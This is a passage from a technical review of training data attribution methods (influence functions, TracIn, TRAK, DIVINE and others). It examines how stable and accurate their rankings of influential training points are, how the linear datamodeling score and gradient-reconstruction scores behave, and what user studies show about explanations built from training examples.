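For a test image with a typical loss, most of the correlations were lower. They were below 0.15 for two ImageNet test images, but retraining was a poor standard there too, because two more passes through the full training data, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one of the images by 0.68. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of points instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

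One finding is more encouraging for short lists. In the small network, the estimates were much better for the 100 highest-scoring training images than for 100 images further down the ranking.

### A different question from leave-one-out

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) deleted 20 random training points, one at a time, for a range of models and split the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts. The errors from treating the model's response as linear and from computing H⁻¹g approximately were small. Most of the gap came from the starting point of retraining, the damping, and stopping training early.

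They concluded that influence functions give good answers to another question, which they named the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the trained model and removes the incentive to fit point i, while penalising changes to the model's predictions on the training data and to its parameters. If the loss is half the squared error and f(x, θ) is the prediction for input x, the new parameters minimise

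(1/n) Σ ½[f(xⱼ, θ) − f(xⱼ, θ̂)]² − (1/n) L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The sum runs over all the training points and compares new predictions with old ones, so the only label left in the formula is that of point i. In the nine-point example without damping, removing A this way gives a slope of 1.75, exactly as refitting does. In neural networks the answers come apart. These are the rank correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the truth on MNIST:

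| Network | Retraining from the original starting values | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations based on 20 points are rough, but the last column clearly differs from the others. Agreement with retraining may look even worse here than in the earlier table from Basu and colleagues because the points removed here were random, while that table covers only high-scoring ones.

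An influence score for a neural network is therefore best read as an estimate of how the existing model would shift if it stopped fitting one point and kept its other predictions roughly in place. Grosse and colleagues adopted this reading for their large language models. Their rankings shouldn't be taken as forecasts of what a model trained without the top passages would do.

### How much the true effects vary

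Better estimates would not help if the leave-one-out effects themselves changed with every run. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. For each of 200 test images, they ranked the training images in two networks that differed only in their random starting values. They then measured the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings, which would be about 10 per cent by chance.

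They also compared single networks that differed in both starting values and data order, and then compared averages over two separate sets of 20 such networks.

| Method | Shared top tenth, different starting values | Shared top tenth, single networks | Shared top tenth, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual retraining | 19% | 17% | 26% |
| Influence functions | 26% | 29% | 29% |
| TracIn | 56% | 62% | 82% |
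| Representer points | 62% | 68% | 93% |

TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training point and a test point at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. The representer method multiplies a training point's error by its similarity to the test input in the network's last hidden layer. Unlike the influence functions, neither method needs a Hessian. K and Søgaard noticed that small changes in the Hessian's damping altered the influence function scores a lot, which may be why averaging failed to steady them.

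The first row is the most worrying because it involves no approximation. Removing the same image from two nearly identical training runs had almost unrelated effects, with a rank correlation of 0.04.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. K and Søgaard planted training images with a hidden mark and a false label, then checked whether each method ranked them highly for test images with the same mark. The representer method failed this test on a second data set of handwritten letters, although its rankings there were among the most stable.

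In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated each training point's effect as a distribution over training runs. They collected 50 models trained with a given point and 50 trained without it, taking five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They used a significance test to compare the average effect with the noise. For a small network trained on 150 images of three digits, the average p-value for actual retraining was 0.33 when the starting weights varied and 0.03 when only the data order varied. With 500 CIFAR10 images, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49. For a larger network, a vision transformer, the average was 0.79 even on the three digits with fixed starting weights.

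The noise is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the test formula treats the 2,500 pairings between the two groups of 50 models as independent. This makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

Nguyen and colleagues did find pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, though these were rare in most settings. They recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs, and warn that some estimators give steadier results than actual retraining does. On the three digits, the cosine between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while the p-value for actual retraining was 0.33.

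### The linear datamodeling score

Since the effect of one point is so hard to measure, researchers now usually test estimators by removing many points at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score. The tester draws a few hundred random subsets of the training data, typically half of it each time, and retrains the model on every subset. For a given test input, the estimator predicts the output of the model trained on subset S by adding up the scores of the points in S:

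G(S) = Σ scoreᵢ, summed over the points i in S

The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over many test inputs. To reduce noise, researchers retrain several times, often five, on each subset and average the outputs.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much models vary when retrained on the same data. They trained 12,000 ResNet-9 networks, 40 on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR10. For a typical test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance caused by changing the half. The ratio was 0.19 for a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Both started from a pretrained model, which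 presumably makes the runs more alike.

If λ now stands for this noise ratio and R for the number of runs averaged on each subset, noise reduces an estimator's ordinary correlation with the truth to

ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

where ρ is the correlation that it would have without noise. On CIFAR10 a perfect estimator would therefore reach only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs and correct for it, which matches the accuracy of the usual five-run procedure with two to five times fewer retrainings.

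The same ratio can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a single point. If the effects of 50,000 images add up and are all about the same size, removing one image changes the output for a test image by about 1/200 of the standard deviation between runs. Measuring that directly would take tens of thousands of runs with the image and as many without it. Unusually influential images have larger effects, but the small size of a typical effect explains why K and Søgaard's leave-one-out rankings looked close to random.

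### How well current estimators do

Vary and colleagues tested four kinds of estimator that researchers use today:

- EK-FAC is the version of influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used for large models. It approximates the curvature layer by layer, so it never has to form the full Hessian.
- TRAK compresses each gradient into a few thousand numbers by random projection and combines scores from several models.
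- SOURCE follows the training path. It divides the run into a few segments and approximates how a point's effect carries through them.
- TracIn also uses checkpoints from along the path, but ignores curvature.

On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.46 with five retrainings per subset. That is far better than chance, but it leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained. Retraining takes too much compute to run this test on large models, so influence rankings for language models with billions of parameters come from estimators that nobody has checked this way at that size.

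### Why a good average says little about the top ten

The linear datamodeling score tests sums over thousands of points, while a global summary uses only the top of the ranking. Suppose that in a training set of 50,000 points, ten have effects of size 10 and the rest have effects of size 1. An estimator that scored the top ten at zero and every other point correctly would still produce sums that had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true sums, because those ten points supply only 2 per cent of the variance between random halves of the training set.

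Random errors also distort the top of the ranking most, because a point can get there by being influential or by having a large error in its favour. Suppose the true effects of 50,000 points follow a bell curve, and each training run adds an independent error with the same spread as those effects. The scores from one run then have a correlation of 0.71 with the true effects, but on average only about one of the ten highest-scoring points belongs to the true top ten, and the top-ten lists from two runs usually have no points in common. If each list instead came from scores averaged over 20 runs, the two would share five or six points.

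Real influence scores have more extreme values than a bell curve, as Grosse and colleagues found for language models, so the most influential points may stand out better than this. A tester would have to measure how much better on the lists themselves. Schoenegger and Roth make a related complaint that earlier evaluations of explanations for single outputs mostly tested the raw scores and ignored how a few examples were selected from them.

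### One model or the training procedure

Averaging over runs makes a list more stable, but it also changes what the list explains. Averaging suits a team that retrains its model every month and wants to know which records will matter again next time. A hospital that has already installed a diagnostic model instead needs to know which patients' records shaped that model, including any effects that arose by chance.

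Attribution methods usually predict how a model would behave on average if someone retrained it. No method can attribute the random part of a new model's behaviour to the data, so *MAGIC* (2025) proposes fixing the randomness. If the starting values and the order of the data stay the same, the final model depends only on the weight given to each training point, and the effect of changing those weights is exactly determined. That effect is specific to one random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run, so a list of influential points could be completely accurate for one seed and still change with the next.

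Averaging can hide variation between runs, since a point that mattered greatly in one run and very little in the others gets a modest average. *f-INE* (2025) takes this variation into account by using a hypothesis test to judge influence against the randomness of training. Across three training runs, its scores varied 64 per cent less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS, a method for language models based on gradient similarity. Three runs are few for measuring variation, though, and lower variation does not show that the scores are correct.

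*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports highly consistent rankings across seeds, but for a narrower target than a whole model. The rankings order training text by how much it helped a language model develop induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. The paper says the seeds test incidental randomness in the pipeline, so the result may not show whether retraining the language model would produce the same rankings.

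### The same effect from different points

The size of the largest effect may stay the same even when the points that produce it change. Konrad and Kuschnig prove a version of this for regressions in which the analyst first has to estimate the role of other variables. Small errors in that first step hardly change the largest possible effect of removing k points, but they can easily change which k points produce it, unless the effect of the most influential set exceeds that of the next by more than the errors.

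Their simulations planted two groups of three influential observations in samples of 1,000 to 10,000. The estimated effect was close to the true one throughout. The method recovered almost exactly the right set when the set size, k, was three or six, because the set then consisted of whole planted groups. At other sizes it had to choose among observations with nearly equal influence, and the sets it selected matched the right ones much less well.

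The errors in those simulations came from the first step and not from random training, but near-ties have the same effect in a neural network. This is harmless if one list of influential points contains P and the next contains its copy Q, because a reader learns the same thing from both. But when the near-tied points are of different kinds, readers of different lists could come away with different ideas about what shaped the model.

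No study seems to have measured how much a global summary overlaps across training runs, for methods that select for diversity, gradient matching or joint effect. The closest comparison is in *Responsibility* (2022), which trained the same small network on MNIST with three seeds and displayed the training images that had changed its outputs most often or most strongly. Some images appeared for all three seeds, but each seed also had images that appeared for no other. The paper counts this as a success because it holds that an explanation should reflect how each model was trained.

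The evidence for stability is better for kinds of data than for individual points. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular models trained on artificial tasks and compared attributions across seeds and checkpoints. Grouping tasks by the process that generated them, rather than treating them individually, raised stability from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence scores, from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn, and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK. In *Small edits, large models*, the same kind of document mattered most for animal-welfare questions in all five training runs. A summary that names kinds of data and gives examples of each is therefore more likely to hold after retraining than a list of ten individual points, although the measured gains are modest.

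## What tests with people and models show

People may learn very little about a model from a list of its influential points, even if retraining produces the same list every time. Researchers test the usefulness of a selected set in four main ways. They can remove the set and retrain, which shows how much the model depends on those points. They can train a new model on the set alone, as Khanna and colleagues did, which shows whether it holds enough information to rebuild the model. They can check whether the set's gradients, suitably weighted, add up to the gradient of an output, which takes no retraining. Or they can show the set to people and ask them to predict what the model will do.

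A set of training points can do well on one test and badly on another. In the nine-point example, removing P and Q changes the slope more than removing any other pair. But if we fit a line to only two points, P and a zero-valued point come closest to the model's slope of 2, with a slope of 2.1, while P and Q give 2.33. Removing P and a zero-valued point lowers the model's slope by only 0.07, because Q and five other zero-valued points remain.

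*I-CEE* (2023) presents a method for choosing example images to suit a user's expertise. To test the chosen images, it retrains a "simulated user", which is itself an image classifier, on them. The labels are the predictions of the model being explained, whether right or wrong. The score is the share of test images on which the simulated user and the model agree. This takes less effort than recruiting people, but the simulated user is an imperfect substitute for them, because people already know what a dog looks like and can't study hundreds of images.

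### Reconstructing the gradient of an output

Schoenegger and Roth tested selections from influence rankings by reconstructing gradients. They fine-tuned three language models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a collection of instructions and responses, then ranked training examples for each of 1,000 test cases. For a test case with gradient gₜ and selected examples with gradients g₁, …, gₖ, they looked for weights w₁, …, wₖ that make the weighted sum of the examples' gradients resemble gₜ. For a single test case, their selection relevance score is

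‖gₜ‖² / ‖gₜ − (w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ)‖²

The reconstruction score, in decibels, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the gradient's squared length to the squared error. A score of 0 dB means the reconstruction is no better than guessing a gradient of zero. At 10 dB the squared error is a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and at −10 dB it is ten times the squared length.

These are the average scores for sets of ten. DataInf approximates influence functions, LESS compares gradients, and BM25 counts shared words.

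| How the ten examples were chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| Influence and facility location (λ = 0.5) | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Bottom of the ranking | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

At face value, the most influential examples explain an output far worse than random ones do, and the least influential explain it best. Adding diversity or coverage helps a little, but sets of influential examples still score far below random sets.

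Much of this pattern could come from the rule that the weights must not be negative and must add up to 1. Schoenegger and Roth wanted to keep irrelevant examples from canceling each other out and to let readers treat the weights as shares of importance. But the rule also prevents the weights from shrinking a long gradient. If all ten selected gradients pointed in the same direction as the test gradient but were 15 times as long, their weighted sum would also be 15 times as long. The error would then be 14 times the length of the test gradient, and the score would be −22.9 dB, which is about what the most influential examples scored. If the weights could add up to 1/15, the reconstruction would be perfect.

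Ten examples with gradients of zero would score exactly 0 dB, and any set with tiny gradients must score close to that. We would expect a score of −0.14 dB from a weighted sum that is unrelated to the test gradient and less than a fifth as long. The least influential examples beat random ones because they add almost nothing to the reconstruction, which keeps their score near 0 dB, a fairly good result on this measure.

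The way the program finds the weights can lower the score further. It calculates the best unrestricted weights, then uses the nearest permitted weights, which may not be the best of those permitted. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and the selected gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). The best unrestricted weights are 0.1 and 0, and the nearest permitted weights are 0.55 and 0.45, which score −13 dB. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 are also permitted and would score 21 dB.

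Schoenegger and Roth tried other rules in preliminary experiments and saw no substantial differences in the final rankings, so the order in the table may be sound. The sizes of the scores are harder to defend. If the weights didn't have to add up to 1, they could all be zero, so no set with the best possible weights would score below 0 dB.

Near-copies of the test cases among the training examples may account for much of the high scores for shared words. At 22 dB, the squared error is less than 1 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and different texts rarely have gradients that similar.

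To check the score, the researchers trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and measured how much more likely this made the original output than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this gain and the score was only 0.09 across all selections. It was 0.58 among selections that scored above 0 dB, so Schoenegger and Roth conclude that high scores are informative.

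The results in their appendix are less favourable. Above 0 dB, the correlation between the score and support for the output was between 0.48 and 0.53 when examples were selected by shared words. When they were selected by DataInf or LESS, it was negative in all three models, ranging from −0.06 to −0.42. The check therefore gives no reason to trust the score for sets chosen by influence.

Schoenegger and Roth defend the good result for the least influential examples by arguing that removing them is least likely to change the prediction, which they consider desirable in supporting examples. Any irrelevant document would also meet that standard. They also say that relevance alone does not make an explanation faithful to the model, and they did not test whether the selections help people.

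Their experiment concerns single outputs, so it bears only indirectly on global summaries. A version for whole models could target the average gradient of many outputs. Its objective would then be much like that of Khanna and colleagues, except that their weights can take any value. Until someone tries this, the very low scores are weak evidence against using influential points to summarise a model.

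### Drawing the decision boundary

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Bhatt and colleagues tested this for a whole model, using their artificial data with two large clusters and one small one. They recruited 20 people online, all with a bachelor's degree and computer science experience. Ten saw sets of five points on a grid, and the other ten saw sets of ten points. Each point's colour showed the model's predicted class. The participants then drew the straight line they thought separated the two classes by typing the coordinates of its ends.

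The table gives the average cosine similarity between the participants' lines and the model's real boundary, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Points shown | DIVINE | Influence alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 (0.25) | 0.59 (0.78) | 0.48 (0.81) |
| 10 | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.88) | 0.33 (0.70) |

DIVINE's lead over influence alone was statistically significant (p = 0.011). Choosing points by influence alone did about as well as choosing them at random, so on this evidence the most influential points did not help in understanding even a very simple model.

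With only ten people in each group, a few bad answers can change the average a lot. Cosine similarity must lie between −1 and 1, so an average of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.88 is possible only if most scores were near one end or the other. Seven people drawing nearly the right line and three drawing a line that scored close to −1 would produce roughly these figures.

A score of 0.99 also doesn't guarantee that a line was nearly right. Bhatt and colleagues compared lines by their pairs of slope and intercept. Their measure treats y = x + 1 and y = 3x + 3 as a perfect match because one pair is a multiple of the other, although the first line rises at 45 degrees and the second at about 72.

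More importantly, no participant saw a set chosen for diversity alone. Ten random points include none from the small cluster about 78 per cent of the time, and someone who sees only the two large clusters could separate them with many different lines. A set of widely spaced points would probably include the small cluster and so rule out some of those lines, whether or not its points were influential. DIVINE could have benefited from this, because the researchers set γ to make the chosen points as far apart as possible. The study shows that spreading the points out helps, but it can't show that influence contributed.

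The task is also unusually easy to present. It has only two inputs, so people can see the whole range of possible data on one grid, and two numbers are enough to describe a straight boundary. Photographs and text can't be presented this simply. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that DIVINE's points could mislead people about the boundary in some cases.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

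For realistic data, most tests with people have used examples chosen to explain single predictions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes how to run such a test so that people can't succeed for the wrong reasons. Participants first saw 16 inputs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. Any improvement could come from the explanations rather than the examples themselves, though practice could also have contributed. The researchers balanced the inputs between the model's correct and incorrect predictions, because otherwise people could do well just by giving the right answer.

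One study tested five kinds of explanation on 32 trained undergraduates, using film reviews and census records. One kind showed the stored prototype most similar to the input and the features that mattered most to the comparison. With these explanations, accuracy on new inputs fell by 2.6 percentage points, well within the 9.6-point margin of error.

In a second task, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of that input. Prototypes raised their accuracy by 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6 (p = 0.032). This was the only significant result among ten combinations of explanation and task. If none of the explanations had any effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be more than one in four.

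A smaller gain comes from *ProtoTEx* (2022), which explains a text classifier's decisions with training examples close to its prototypes. People who saw five of these examples predicted the classifier's decision correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for people who saw five random ones. Guessing would have given 40 per cent. But people with random examples said they couldn't make a prediction in 23.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for people with the chosen examples. Without those cases, accuracy was about 56 per cent with random examples and 54 per cent with chosen ones, so the chosen examples made people more willing to answer but apparently no more accurate.

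In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 participants to predict which of two labels an image classifier would give to a photograph. Some participants also saw four training images, two for each label. These were either picked at random or chosen so that a second model trained on them would make the same decision as the classifier.

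Overall, showing people training images made no significant difference to their predictions, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Among people who saw images, well-chosen ones led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08). The researchers had selected the well-chosen images for each photograph individually, an advantage that a global summary can't have.

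In the same study, participants who saw no explanation predicted 85 per cent of the classifier's correct decisions but only 33 per cent of its errors, because they expected it to choose the label they would have chosen themselves. A summary has to overcome this expectation. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the classifier made people better at predicting its errors but somewhat worse at predicting its correct decisions. Training images mainly helped with categories people didn't know well, such as similar breeds of terrier, and only when the classifier was right.

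Studies with people are slow and hard to scale, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can bypass the explanations. A language model may already be good at predicting what another model will do, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of whether an explanation would help a person.

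No study seems to have tested how well people can predict an image or text model's outputs on new inputs after seeing a few of its globally influential training points.

### Trust and understanding

Bhatt and colleagues also showed people influential points for their classifier of clothing photographs and asked how much they trusted the model. Participants first saw one random image from each of the ten classes, to show them what the model was supposed to recognise. They then saw ten images chosen by DIVINE and ten chosen by influence alone, and rated the model's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 for each set. The average rating was 4.1 for DIVINE and 2.6 for influence alone (p = 0.003).

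The paper's main text lists 20 participants for this study, but according to the appendix, ten people answered only a preliminary question about which set was more diverse, and ten others did the main tasks, including the trust ratings. The p-value is also more consistent with ten ratings per set than with twenty.

The main problem is that both sets came from the same model, so the 1.5-point difference can't reflect how good the model is. A larger sample would not fix this. One participant explained that "[DIVINE] has more variety so it is more trustworthy". If the images that most influenced a classifier are nearly all alike, that is some reason to worry about the classifier, and a more varied list can hide that similarity.

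The other questions were about preferences. All the participants in the preliminary study considered DIVINE's top five images the most diverse, and 80 per cent of those in the main study said the same of its top ten, which confirms that people can see the diversity the method maximises. For one misclassified photograph, half the participants found DIVINE's three images the most useful explanation, 30 per cent chose relative influence and 20 per cent chose ordinary influence. One person complained that the diverse images might include "conflicting" items.

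The user study of AIDE relies on opinions too. Nematov and colleagues showed explanations of three predictions to 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors. The explanation helped 31 of them, by their own account, understand a correct prediction, 26 a wrong one, and 24 an ambiguous one. The researchers left out rival methods because participants might have guessed which one they were supposed to prefer. But volunteers who see only one method can just as easily guess that they are supposed to like it. The researchers also didn't test whether the volunteers could predict the classifier's next decision.

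People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal also collected ratings of how well each explanation showed the reasons for that behaviour, and found no sign that higher-rated explanations helped people make better predictions.

Examples can make people more forgiving of a model's mistakes. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people, showing some of them similar past cases to explain a classifier's decisions. Those participants judged its misclassifications to be more correct than the others did. A badly written 4 that the model classifies as a 9 presumably looks more like a 9 beside several similar 9s. Participants still trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above about 4 per cent.

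The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports similar results from other user studies. Explanations based on examples or rules often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including wrong ones. Individual explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the model's confidence. Readers of a global summary may be deciding whether to use a model at all, and a persuasive list of training points could make them trust a bad one.

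### Finding errors in the data

Influence rankings have done better at finding wrong labels, although this mostly tests the ranking, not what a reader understands. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails in a spam data set, then simulated an inspector who checked emails in order of influence and corrected any wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than checking them in order of training loss or at random.

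The method also finds real labeling mistakes. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examined data in which people had marked which of two responses they preferred. Of the 100 examples at the top of the influence ranking, 47 had the wrong label, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 had the wrong label.

Short lists are less dependable when the data are complicated. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped some training labels and, for one misclassified test image from each data set, listed the ten training images that had done the most harm. For handwritten digits, all ten had flipped labels. For chest X-rays, only three did, and the harmful images also included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Checking X-ray labels, unlike checking digits, takes a radiologist, and a list of mostly correct labels may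 waste the radiologist's time.

*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) compared several influence-based scores on images and tables. Self-influence was effective at finding mislabelled examples, but none of the scores could detect anomalous inputs. The training data may therefore contain unusual inputs even if a list of influential points includes none.

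### What developers ask for

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who might use lists of influential training points. They all worked with machine learning, in fields such as health care and recruitment, but none had heard of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. People who only used a finished system were generally not interested in its training data, but developers were, because they blamed bad data for most of their models' faults.

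The developers wanted to see different kinds of training examples. Some wanted mislabelled or unusual data, which influence scores tend to rank highly. One wanted examples that the model classifies with high confidence, because these show what it has learned, but influence scores usually rank such examples near the bottom.

In a follow-up survey, 31 developers tried a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The tool explained an error by showing training examples, and the developers could choose to see between one and ten. They significantly preferred ten, but since that was the maximum, it is unclear how many they would have wanted without a limit. They had no significant preference between ranking examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight, although most research uses removal.

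The surveyed developers preferred groups of examples, which supports work on choosing sets of training points. But they were picking settings for explanations of single errors rather than a whole model, and the survey did not test whether the examples they chose helped them find the cause of an error.
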